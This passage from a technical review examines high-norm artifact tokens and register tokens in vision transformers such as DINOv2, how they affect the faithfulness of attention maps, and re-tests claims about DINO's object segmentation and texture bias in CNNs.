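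It is less clear how much the model depends on that information. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also examined vision transformers and described their few enormous activations as "fixed but crucial biases". That description agrees with the experiment in which a fixed key and value restored OpenCLIP-B's accuracy.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, tested whether models trained with register tokens depend on the image-specific content of those tokens. Setting the registers of a small DINOv3 model to zero reduced its classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy stayed at about 62% when they replaced the registers with their average over many images, with matching random noise, or with registers from other images. The model therefore needed plausible register values, but not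 the ones from the particular image. Replacing [CLS] with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which shows that the replacement test can detect image-specific information.

Parodi and colleagues tested only small and base models, and the DINOv2 models of those sizes have no distinct high-norm tokens, so their results may not apply to DINOv2-g. They also measured tasks such as classification and matching points between images, which may not need everything the registers contain.

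Registers carry usable information about an individual image, even if a classifier can often do without it. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained probes to predict an image's average colour from DINOv2's tokens. A probe given all the patch tokens explained 57.3% of the variation in colour between images, and adding the registers raised this to 66.3%. Adding registers from the wrong images gave no improvement on average. The researchers also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from patch tokens and registers. When they kept the patch tokens but took the registers from a recoloured copy of the image, the output shifted towards the new colours.

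### Why the tokens form

One explanation involves the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one. If a head responds to written text and the picture contains none, it must still distribute all of its weight. Spreading the weight evenly would mix irrelevant information into the token being updated, while placing most of it on a token with a small value vector would change very little. Researchers call a token that collects attention this way an attention sink.

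The idea comes from research on language models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) notes that attention sinks are often attributed to softmax normalisation. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) cites work in which sink tokens receive much attention but have unusually small value vectors. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), extends the explanation to vision. In this account, attention heads that need to make almost no change push the softmax inputs to extreme values, and very large activations arise as a by-product.

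Some proposed remedies let a head give out less than its full weight. One of them, the "softmax-off-by-one", adds 1 to the denominator:

$$a_i=\frac{\exp(x_i)}{1+\sum_j\exp(x_j)}$$

If all 196 patches score −10, the ordinary softmax still gives each 1/196 of the weight. The modified version gives them less than 1% in total, so the head doesn't need a sink.

Jiang and colleagues' added fixed key and value gave each head something else to attend to, and the model then worked well without high-norm tokens, which supports the softmax explanation. But DINO and DINOv2-B also use the softmax and have no distinct high-norm tokens, so the softmax cannot be the only cause. The training method also seems to matter. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found no massive activations in a large model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, but did find one dimension with a large value in every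 token.

#### How the vectors grow in the same direction

Wang and colleagues attribute the shared direction to repeated multiplication. If every layer stretches vectors by a factor of 1.3 along one direction and leaves the others unchanged, a vector's component along that direction will be almost 14 times as large after ten layers, and the vector will point mostly that way regardless of its initial direction.

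To test this on DINOv2-g, they approximated each layer by a matrix, using a simplified model with only one token. They multiplied the matrices and calculated which output direction the product stretched most. After layer 20, this direction closely matched the measured direction of real high-norm tokens, although the calculation used no photographs. Limiting how much the model's weights could stretch a vector also reduced the high norms.

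This explains why high-norm tokens resemble each other, but not why only some patches develop high norms, since every token passes through the same layers. Register neurons partly explain this because they are active only at certain patches. Their large output weights in a few dimensions could also produce the shared direction, although Jiang and colleagues examined those weights in OpenCLIP-B, not DINOv2-g.

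#### Why the background

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) attribute the model's use of background patches to a shortcut learned in training, which they call "lazy aggregation". A label for the whole image does not indicate where the object is, and background patches often outnumber object patches. Because attention connects every patch to every other, the model can spread information about the object into the background and collect it from there.

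For each image, Shi and colleagues found the patch whose token was most similar to [CLS] and checked whether it lay inside a box around the object. It did in 42.7% of images for a ViT and 68.4% for a ResNet. The ViT's score was already low early in training and hardly changed, while the high norms in DINOv2 appear only after a third of training. They therefore consider high norms a late symptom of the shortcut.

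To test the role of long-range attention, they trained small ViTs in which some or all layers could attend only within local windows:

| Layers with local windows | Most similar patch inside the box (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1 | 72.3 |
| Four | 52.1 | 71.7 |
| All | 59.8 | 63.9 |

Restricting attention moved the most similar patch towards the object, as the theory predicts, but the larger change also lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. DINO has no high-norm tokens yet shows the same background preference, scoring only 45.3% on the box test, compared with 71.1% for a ResNet trained by the same method. The theory therefore explains why [CLS] resembles background patches better than it explains why some of those patches have very large norms.

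#### Reading from [CLS] too early

Ma and colleagues selected background patches that attract unusual attention in the last layer of DINOv2-L and traced them back through the model. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches began to attend heavily to the [CLS] token, which received up to 0.40 of their attention. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and [CLS] began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. Jiang and colleagues found the model's register neurons at the same layer where the norms rose.

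To test whether the earlier event caused the later one, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention any patch could give to [CLS]. They divided the excess among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights. For example, if a patch gives [CLS] 0.40 of its attention and the limit is 0.1, its other weights grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. They did not directly change the attention that [CLS] gives to patches.

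| Limit on a patch's attention to [CLS] | Average norm of the selected patches | Average norm of other background patches | Share of [CLS] attention on the selected patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

Completely blocking the connection reduced the selected patches' norms by 76.3% and their share of [CLS] attention by about 60%. The effect grew steadily as the limit tightened, which is good evidence that reading from [CLS] contributes to the high norms. Reading from [CLS] could also directly explain the probe results, since it would bring information about the whole image into these patches.

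The connection is only part of the cause, because when it was blocked, the selected patches still had norms about two and a half times those of other background patches. Ma and colleagues also offer a simplified mathematical model in which repeated reading makes patches increasingly similar to [CLS]. But this happens to every patch in the model, and they acknowledge that it does not explain why only some develop high norms.

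In all their experiments, Ma and colleagues modified models that had already been trained with the connection in place. Training a large model from the start with the connection blocked would show whether high-norm tokens still form, but they left this for future work because of its cost.

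## What attention maps show after register tokens are added

Adding register tokens to a vision transformer moves the high norms out of its patches and removes the bright spots from its attention maps. The cleaner maps are easier to read, but they are more accurate only if the output comes from the patches they highlight. This seems roughly true of small DINOv2 models, but in the largest ones the output comes mostly from tokens that the maps leave out.

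### Training a model with registers

Darcet and colleagues insert the registers just after the patch projection. Each register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image, then takes part in attention in every layer, as [CLS] does. The model discards the registers at the end, so they can affect its output only by changing other tokens through attention.

The researchers trained three kinds of model with and without registers. The models with registers had no high-norm patch tokens at the output, and their performance stayed about the same or improved slightly:

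| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%), without → with | Labelling varied scenes, overlap (%), without → with | Depth error (lower is better), without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 |

One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2-L's attention maps. Adding more improved ImageNet accuracy further, while scene labelling and depth estimation each seemed to work best with a particular number. Darcet and colleagues chose four, which adds less than 2% to the computation.

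The registers took over the role of the high-norm patch tokens. A classifier that identified aircraft models from a single token reached 73.3% accuracy with a high-norm patch token from a model without registers, and 71.1% with the register from a model that had one. Ordinary patch tokens hardly changed. A readout identified their position in the grid 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with four. Registers therefore free the few patches that the model had been reusing, but the model still gathers information about the whole image outside [CLS].

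Registers are less effective in some models, such as DeiT-III Small, where Bach and colleagues found that they only partly reduced the artifacts and modestly improved performance.

### Adding a register to a finished model

Retraining a large model is expensive, so Jiang and colleagues found a way to add a register to an existing one. They append a token of zeros and shift the register neurons' activity to it, as they had shifted it between patches. The high norm then forms on the added token.

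They compared this test-time register with the trained kind. For the last column of the table, they turned the [CLS] attention map into an outline and measured its overlap with a human-drawn outline of the object:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Scene labelling, overlap (%) | Depth error | Attention map, overlap with object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 86.3 | 48.2 | 0.387 | 38.3 |
| DINOv2-L, trained registers | 86.7 | 49.1 | 0.382 | 33.9 |
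| DINOv2-L, test-time register | 86.3 | 49.1 | 0.378 | 38.9 |
| OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 40.2 | 0.603 | 34.7 |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 77.5 | 40.3 | 0.595 | 40.0 |

The test-time register matches trained registers on most tasks. This comparison is loose because the model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, so small differences could be due to its random starting point.

The last column shows that judging maps by eye can mislead. The attention maps of the model with trained registers look clean, but they overlap less with the object than the original model's spotted maps. The same model did best on the share of pixels on the correct side of the object's outline, with 91.4% against 87.6%. Both scores measure how well the map covers the object, not whether the model used it.

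A single test-time register is usually enough. Spreading the activations over five registers instead of one barely changed what the other tokens received from them, with a cosine similarity of 0.985. Jiang and colleagues also combined the four registers of a trained model into one token, which gave a similarity of 0.834. Holding large activations therefore seems to be most, but not all, of what trained registers do.

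#### Vision-language models

LLaVA-Llama-3-8B uses a CLIP network to turn images into tokens for a language model. Jiang and colleagues identified 100 register neurons among roughly 100,000 in the CLIP network and moved their activity to a test-time register. LLaVA's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no benchmark score changed by more than 0.8 points.

They then plotted how much attention the language model paid to each image token as it produced the answer, averaged over all layers and heads. In the original model, the map had bright spots at the high-norm tokens. Adding the register removed these spots, and in one example the map then showed that the model had attended to the wrong part of the image for "the man closest to us". The evidence that the register makes the maps clearer consists of selected examples like this one.

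The language model never receives the register, so its attention map isn't missing any attention to the register. But the image tokens exchange information inside the CLIP network before they reach the language model. Even a clean map therefore shows only which image tokens the language model attended to, and the information in a token may come from elsewhere in the picture.

### The patch integration assumption

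People who read an attention map usually assume that the model's summary of the image is a weighted average of patch features, and that the map shows the weights. Lappe and Giese call this the patch integration assumption. If the assumption holds, a bright patch contributed a lot to the summary.

Registers add a second source. Leaving aside what [CLS] reads from itself, the result of attention in the last layer is

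$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\underbrace{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_i v_i}_{\text{patch sum}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}a_j v_j}_{\text{register sum}}$$

where *a* is the attention weight on a token and *v* is its value vector. The attention map displays only the weights in the patch sum.

Suppose the patches receive 90% of the attention in one image and 10% in another, split among the patches in the same proportions. Software that stretches each map to fill the colour scale will draw identical heatmaps, even though the registers in the second image receive nine times as much attention as all the patches together.

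Lappe and Giese measured how attention was divided between patches and registers in the last layer of the four published DINOv2 models with registers: small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). They used everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. In the small and base models, most of the attention went to patches. The large and giant models gave more of it to registers. The division also varied widely between images in the giant model, with patches receiving most of the attention for some images and almost none for others.

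Parodi and colleagues report that, in the two smaller models, the share of [CLS]'s last-layer attention that went to registers was 17.9% for small and 25.6% for base.

Registers could receive a large share of attention and still have little influence, because their value vectors may be short or may repeat what the patches already provide. Lappe and Giese therefore tested the two sums separately.

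### Reading from patches alone or registers alone

One experiment compared the model's normal output with two altered outputs. Setting the last-layer attention to all registers to zero gave an output based only on patches, and setting the attention to all patches to zero gave one based only on registers.

Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), asks whether two sets of outputs arrange the same images in the same way. For example, two photographs of dogs that lie close together in one set should also lie close together in the other. If each row of *X* and *Y* holds the output for one image, after subtracting the average over all images, then

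$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\;\mathrm{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

The matrix *XX*ᵀ lists the similarity of every pair of images. The formula compares two such lists and gives 1 when they are the same apart from overall scale.

In the small and base models, the patch-only output matched the normal output almost perfectly, but the match became much worse as the models grew. In the giant model, the register-only output was closer to the normal output than the patch-only output was. The results on ImageNet photographs were the same.

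A classification test supported the same conclusion. Lappe and Giese trained a classifier on the normal output for a single photograph from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They gave it the patch-only or register-only output for a new photograph from each class and checked whether the correct class was among its top five guesses. The classifier did poorly with patch-only outputs from the large and giant models.

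This test is weaker than the first because a classifier trained on normal outputs could fail on patch-only outputs that still contain the class information but are shifted. CKA is not affected by a constant shift, a rotation or a change of overall scale, so none of these could explain its low values.

The similarity list also shows exactly what an attention map leaves out. If *X*ₚ holds the patch sums and *X*ᵣ the register sums, then

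$$XX^{\top}=X_pX_p^{\top}+X_rX_r^{\top}+X_pX_r^{\top}+X_rX_p^{\top}$$

The map helps to explain *X*ₚ, but *X*ₚ fully determines only the first of the four terms. In the giant model, that term alone is a poor guide to the total.

Even so, the giant model may be using the image. The registers start out the same for every image, so anything they hold about a particular one must have come from its patches in earlier layers. A last-layer map cannot show which patches those were.

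#### An output at right angles to the patch sum

Lappe and Giese illustrate the problem with one photograph. The giant model with registers produced a clean attention map for it, but the patch sum was almost perpendicular to the full attention output, with a cosine similarity of −0.0092.

They conclude that the map fails to trace the output to the patches, which is correct, but it would be wrong to infer that the patches had no effect. Let *p* be the patch sum and *r* the register sum. The sign of the cosine similarity is the sign of

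$$p\cdot(p+r)=\|p\|^2+p\cdot r$$

The cosine similarity between the full output and the patch sum *p* can be negative only if the rest of the output, *r*, points partly against *p* and more than cancels it in that direction. For example, if *p* is (1, 0) and *r* is (−1.03, 3), the full output is (−0.03, 3), and its cosine similarity with *p* is about −0.01. Removing the patch sum would still turn the output by about 18 degrees. A value near zero therefore shows that the patch sum is a poor substitute for the output, but how much the patch sum influences the output has to be measured separately.

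The photograph is also an extreme case. Lappe and Giese say that not every image shows such a large gap, so the CKA results are better evidence about the model in general.

### The same problem without registers

Removing the registers does not solve the problem, because [CLS] can store information too. Each attention layer adds its result to the vector that the token already had, through a skip connection. In a model without registers, the last attention layer therefore gives

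$$o_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_i v_i+a_{\mathrm{CLS}}v_{\mathrm{CLS}}+o_{\mathrm{CLS}}^{\mathrm{prev}}$$

The last term is the [CLS] vector from the previous layer. It has no attention weight, so attention maps can't show it. If the previous vector is (10, 0) and the patches add (0, 1), the result is (10, 1), which is only 6 degrees from the previous vector. A map of the patch weights would then show only how much each patch was weighted in this small change.

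Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch sum and the previous [CLS] vector in the original DINOv2 models. Both contributed substantially in the small, base and large models, but the previous vector dominated in the giant model. They also measured, after each layer, how similar [CLS] was to its final value. In the three smaller models, the similarity jumped at the last layer. In the giant model, it rose smoothly, and [CLS] was already close to its final value one layer before the end.

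As with high-norm tokens, a few very large entries that are the same for every image could dominate both measurements, so the previous [CLS] vector could be long but contain little about the particular image. CKA removes any constant part by subtracting the average over images. Under CKA, the patch features also matched the normal output poorly in the larger models, which makes the conclusion much more secure.

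The giant model's attention maps have misleading spots only without registers, but with or without registers, the patches in the map are a minor source of the final summary.

### Why the small and base models pass

Lappe and Giese suggest that the larger models have more capacity than they need. They can summarize the image before the last layer and store the summary in a few tokens, from which [CLS] copies it. The late jump in similarity indicates that a small model is still collecting information from patches in its last layer. This explanation fits the measurements, but nobody has tested it directly, for example by varying depth and width separately.

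An experiment by Parodi and colleagues supports the claim that attention maps from the small and base DINOv2 models with registers lose little when the registers are left out. Swapping registers between images barely changed classification accuracy, which went from 67.3% to 67.8% in the small model and from 74.5% to 74.7% in the base model. The registers received up to a quarter of the attention from [CLS], but the classifier did not need any information they contained about the particular image.

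The experiment also shows that attention shares are a poor measure of influence, since a token can receive a lot of attention yet contribute nearly the same vector every time. The blocking tests are therefore more important than the shares for the giant model too.

#### DINOv3

DINOv3, Meta's successor to DINOv2, keeps the registers. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes it as learning its [CLS], register and patch tokens together from the start of training. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), DINOv3's developers noticed that patch outputs became more similar to [CLS] and lost local detail during long training, so they added a new training objective that preserves the pattern of similarities between patches.

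That objective preserves the information in the patches, but it does not require [CLS] to attend to them. Parodi and colleagues found that in DINOv3, [CLS] gives registers 29.1% of its last-layer attention in the small model and 30.6% in the base model, more than in DINOv2 models of the same sizes. Swapping registers between images again barely changed accuracy, which went from 73.3% to 73.4% in the base model.

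Among available studies of DINOv3, Parodi and colleagues' comes closest to repeating Lappe and Giese's work, but it covers only the model sizes that passed in DINOv2. It also measures task performance instead of comparing the patch-only output with the full output. It is still unknown whether the largest DINOv3 models violate the patch integration assumption.

### Patches that know the class

A map can also bypass attention. Some researchers apply the model's final classifier to each patch token separately, as if it were the summary of the whole image, and plot the score for the correct class. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested how often patches on the object score higher on average than patches on the background:

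| DINOv2 model | Without registers (% of images) | With registers (% of images) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 96.7 | 97.7 |
| Base | 94.4 | 97.9 |
| Large | 63.5 | 41.1 |
| Giant | 75.6 | 96.8 |

The giant model did much better with registers, but the large model did much worse, and its maps scored the background higher than the foreground in most images. Schaffer and colleagues conclude that registers do not explain why maps are reversed in some models. The models with and without registers come from separate training runs, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the registers.

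The giant model's score of 96.8% is compatible with Lappe and Giese's findings because the two studies measure different things. A patch token can contain information about the class even if [CLS] takes little from it in the last layer. The classifier supplied with DINOv2 takes both [CLS] and the average of all the patch tokens as input, so the patches have a direct route to the prediction that a [CLS] attention map doesn't show.

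### Weighting attention by gradients

Another remedy leaves the network alone and changes how researchers draw the map. An attention weight shows how much a token is read, while a gradient can show whether reading more of it would change the answer. For one attention head with output *o* = Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, the effect of the weight on token *i* on a score *y* is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial o}\cdot v_i$$

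If a background token receives 40% of the attention but its value vector is close to zero, this gradient is also close to zero, and the bright spot disappears. The same happens if the value vector is long but points in a direction that does not affect the score. Darcet and colleagues observed something compatible with this in OpenCLIP, where maps made from value vectors showed no spots even without registers, although maps made from keys and queries did.

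*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that generate text about images. For each word the model produces, DEX-AR calculates the gradient of that word's score with respect to the attention on every image token in every layer. It gives more weight to attention heads whose largest gradient is on the image and ignores those whose largest gradient is on the text. It then adds up the results to produce one map per word.

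To test the maps, the researchers covered the highest-ranked pixels and measured how much less confident the model became in the correct answer. They also measured the overlap between the maps and the outlines of objects. In the table, "attention × gradient" is an older method that multiplies the two quantities:

| Test | Model | Raw attention | Attention × gradient | DEX-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
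| Covering top pixels, ImageNet (higher is better) | LLaVA-1.5 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 2.31 |
| Covering top pixels, ImageNet (higher is better) | BakLLaVA | 11.47 | 12.60 | 18.10 |
| Overlap with objects (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | 19.1 | 24.2 | 36.3 |
| Overlap with objects (%) | BakLLaVA | 19.6 | 24.2 | 35.9 |

DEX-AR did best throughout, but gradients alone do not guarantee a better map. On LLaVA-1.5, attention multiplied by its gradient did worse than raw attention in the test that covers pixels. DEX-AR's lead may come as much from choosing the right heads as from removing spots.

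The evidence about the spots themselves is qualitative. Bousselham and colleagues show example images in which the raw attention maps have bright cells on empty background and the DEX-AR maps do not. They infer that the model does not rely on those tokens for the word in question. They did not count how many high-norm tokens the method suppresses, or remove the tokens to see whether the model's answer changed.

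Gradient weighting also can't show what a token contains. If the model stores information about the whole image in a background patch and later uses it, the gradient there will be large and the spot will rightly stay in the map, but the spot won't be evidence about the background itself.

### Two views on how to build a readable model

The case for registers is mainly practical, since they remove the spots with little overhead and slightly improve tasks that depend on individual patches. *DINO-QPM* (2026), which builds an interpretable classifier on top of DINOv2, reports a significant benefit from using the versions with registers. Such a method uses the patch features directly, so it benefits from clean ones whether or not the [CLS] token attends to them.

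Registers also make patch features less dependent on [CLS]. When Parodi and colleagues set [CLS] to zero throughout the small DINOv2, its score for labelling pixels in photographs fell from 70.8% to 33.7%. With registers, the score fell only from 71.3% to 70.7%. Setting a token to zero can exaggerate how much a model depends on it, as their work on registers showed, so the first drop may overstate that dependence. But the contrast suggests that registers help separate local features from the global summary.

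Lappe and Giese object to this separation because, if the summary no longer depends on the final patch features, the last layer can't show which parts of the image it came from. They recommend building interpretable models without registers and adding the [CLS] token only at the end, so that it has to collect its information from the patches. To keep the model from storing global information in background patches instead, they suggest constraining the patch tokens directly, as Wang and colleagues did by fine-tuning DINOv2 so that patch tokens resemble their neighbours.

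This design would satisfy the patch integration assumption by construction, but a bright patch in the map might not mark the right part of the picture, because the patches would still exchange information in every earlier layer. Lappe and Giese have not trained such a model, and they acknowledge that it might do worse at classifying whole images.

One design between these two is Jiang and colleagues' fixed key and value, which restored OpenCLIP's accuracy without any high-norm tokens. Unlike a register, it cannot store a summary of a particular image. But it leaves the skip connection in place, and nobody has run the patch-only test on a model that uses it.

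In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) keep both [CLS] and patch tokens but question why the network processes them identically. They found that the normalisation layers of standard models already treat the two differently, and they propose making this separation explicit with specialised normalisation. This could reduce the conflict between global and local features, but it does not force [CLS] to take its information from the patches in the last layer.

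An attention map means something different in a model without a [CLS] token. Swin and PVT have no such token, so Baxevanakis and colleagues made their maps by averaging the attention that each token receives from all the others. A bright cell in such a map marks a token that many others attend to, which does not necessarily mean that it contributed to the model's answer.

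## Well-known claims re-tested: object segmentation, texture bias and token roles

The artifacts described above can also distort general claims about what vision models learn. Three such claims are that self-supervised transformers outline objects without human labels, that CNNs prefer texture to shape, and that register tokens hold meaning while high-norm tokens hold texture. The first two hold in a narrower form than usually stated, and the evidence for the third is weak.

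### Object outlines in DINO's attention

DINO trains a student network, without labels, to match a teacher network's output across different crops of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, reported that DINO's features "contain explicit information about the semantic segmentation of an image", and that this information emerges less clearly in supervised transformers and in CNNs.

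To measure it, they took the last-layer attention from [CLS] and kept the patches that together received 60% of it. They compared this mask with human-drawn outlines in the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The table gives the score of each model's best attention head:

| Small ViT | Random weights (%) | Supervised (%) | DINO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
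| 16-pixel patches | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8-pixel patches | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

The untrained networks show how much of the score comes from the architecture and the scoring method alone. If a mask covers a random 60% of an image and the object fills a quarter of it, the two overlap on 15% of the image and together cover 70%, which gives a score of 15/70, or 21%. The untrained networks score about the same. DINO's score is twice as high, so its training must have contributed.

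Choosing the best of six heads requires labelled outlines, so the procedure is not fully unsupervised. Every model had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but a map averaged over the heads might score lower. A fixed mask at the centre of every image would be another useful baseline, because photographers tend to centre their subject.

Caron and colleagues also used the patch tokens to follow objects through video, matching each patch to similar patches in earlier frames. With 8-pixel patches, DINO scored 69.9 and a supervised ViT 66.0, so the supervised network had kept most of the spatial information even though its last-layer attention did not outline objects. Patch size mattered more than the training method, since DINO with 16-pixel patches scored only 61.8.

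The contrast also depends on the layer. *Teaching Matters* (2022) repeated the mask test at every layer of several transformers. Supervised and CLIP models scored much lower than self-supervised ones in the late layers, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. Someone who looked only at the last layer could wrongly conclude that supervised transformers never separate objects from their background.

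Other training methods produce maps like DINO's. *Teaching Matters* found comparable masks in MoCo, which learns to tell images apart, and in MAE and BEiT, which learn to fill in hidden patches. These results suggest that the property is not exclusive to student-teacher training like DINO's, although *ViTAMINS* (2026) still describes this as unclear. The property can also emerge when a model is trained with labels. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) trained CRATE, a transformer with a different internal design, on ordinary labelled classification, and CRATE's best attention head outlined objects more accurately than a supervised ViT's.

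The crops used in training probably matter too. DINO compares two large crops with each other and with several small ones. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) attribute the quality of DINO's semantic features mainly to matching the two large crops, and found that the small ones added little for the same amount of computation. Caron and colleagues had found that small crops clearly improved classification. The results are compatible, because Sunagad and colleagues argue that classification accuracy does not fully measure semantic quality.

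### Finding objects with LOST

The object-finding algorithm LOST uses the key vectors from DINO's last layer, not the attention map, though later work often cites it as evidence that DINO's attention finds objects. In *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) based LOST on the assumptions that patches on an object resemble one another more than they resemble the background, and that the object covers less area than the background.

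For each patch *p* with key *k*, LOST counts the patches whose keys have a non-negative dot product with it:

$$d_p=\sum_q a_{pq},\qquad a_{pq}=\begin{cases}1 & k_p\cdot k_q\ge 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The patch with the lowest count becomes the seed. Suppose a dog covers 36 of an image's 196 patches, and every patch matches only the patches in its own region. Each dog patch then has a count of 36 and each background patch has a count of 160, so a dog patch becomes the seed.

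LOST next takes the patches with the lowest counts, typically 100 of them, and keeps those that match the seed. It compares every patch in the image with this group and marks those similar to the group overall. It then draws a box around the connected region that contains the seed. If the dog filled 120 patches, the seed would be in the background, a failure that Siméoni and colleagues acknowledge.

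On the VOC 2007 photographs, LOST, which uses the transformer's keys to locate objects, passed the usual box-overlap test in 61.9% of images with a small DINO transformer. Boxes made from the best head's attention map passed in 45.8%, so the keys were more useful than the attention for locating objects.

DINO training was not sufficient by itself. A ResNet-50 trained with DINO scored 36.8%, below a supervised VGG16 at 42.0%.

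#### What registers change

High-norm tokens can break LOST's first assumption. If five of them lie on empty sky and match only one another, each has a count of 5, far below the dog's 36. The seed then falls on the sky. This is a likely reason for DINOv2's poor results, and Darcet and colleagues tested it by running LOST on models trained with and without registers:

| Model | VOC 2007, without registers (%) | VOC 2007, with registers (%) | COCO, without registers (%) | COCO, with registers (%) |
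|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 35.3 | 55.4 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| DeiT-III | 11.7 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 38.8 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 27.9 |

Adding registers raised DINOv2's score on VOC 2007 by 20.1 points and also improved images of the algorithm's intermediate steps. These DINOv2 models used antialiasing, so the stripes caused by resizing position embeddings cannot explain the gain. The high-norm tokens had therefore hidden much of the object information in DINOv2's keys.

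OpenCLIP is an exception because its score fell slightly even though registers removed its high-norm tokens too. LOST used this model's value vectors instead of its keys, and the values showed no bright spots even without registers. High-norm tokens therefore harm a method only if they affect the vectors it uses. Using values does not always help, because Darcet and colleagues also used them for DeiT-III, which had the lowest score in the table.

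OpenCLIP's results also show that removing artifacts does not create object information, since the model with registers still scored almost 25 points lower than the original DINO. Small differences between models are less meaningful, because Darcet and colleagues used different vectors for different models and adjusted the threshold at which LOST treats two patches as similar.

Caron and colleagues' claim holds for the original DINO, which has no distinct high-norm tokens and clearly outperforms the untrained network. The claim does not necessarily hold for every self-supervised transformer, and self-supervision is not required for the effect. A good outline also doesn't prove that the output depends mainly on the object. In Shi and colleagues' test, the patch most similar to DINO's [CLS] token usually lay outside the object's box.

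### Texture and shape in conflict

The claim that CNNs prefer texture comes from pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of these pictures with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They used 16 categories and only source images that all four of their networks had classified correctly.

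They counted the answers that matched the picture's shape, *n*ₛ, and those that matched its texture, *n*ₜ, and ignored all the others:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People scored 95.9%, while ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet, unlike people, are strongly biased towards texture.

They also showed that convolution does not make texture bias inevitable. When they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose to 81%. The paper's title limits the claim to networks trained on ImageNet, and readers who drop that condition mistake a result of training for a property of all CNNs.

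#### Random cropping in training

Standard ImageNet training repeatedly cuts a random piece from each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to 224 by 224 pixels. A small crop of a cat may show plenty of fur but no complete outline, so texture becomes the more dependable cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested this explanation by training the same networks with random crops or centre crops:

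| Network | Shape bias, random crops (%) | Shape bias, centre crops (%) | ImageNet accuracy, random → centre (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 | 37.5 | 56.4 → 50.7 |
| VGG16 | 11.2 | 15.8 | 71.8 → 62.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 28.4 | 76.6 → 70.7 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1 | 27.9 | 80.3 → 77.3 |

Centre crops raised the shape bias of all four networks, but they still chose texture more often than shape. The centre-crop networks were also less accurate, which complicates the comparison because changing the learning rate and weight decay produced a similar trade-off between accuracy and shape bias. However, the centre-crop networks had a higher shape bias throughout training, so the difference does not depend on when training stopped.

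Hermann and colleagues then combined several changes to ResNet-50's training. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 36.1%. Then requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph raised it to 48.7%, the largest increase from any single change. With stronger versions of these changes and longer training, shape bias reached 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 71.1%.

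Random cropping is therefore one cause of texture bias, and the bias is real in networks trained with it. As with the padding around aeroplane pictures, the network learned a cue that preprocessing had made more useful. Attributing the whole bias to the convolutional architecture would be a false finding.

#### Suppressing one cue at a time

A network that chooses texture when texture and shape conflict may still use shape in ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. They also criticised the design of the conflict pictures, because style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object and carries over colours and small shapes. People in the original study answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have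 encouraged them to choose by shape.

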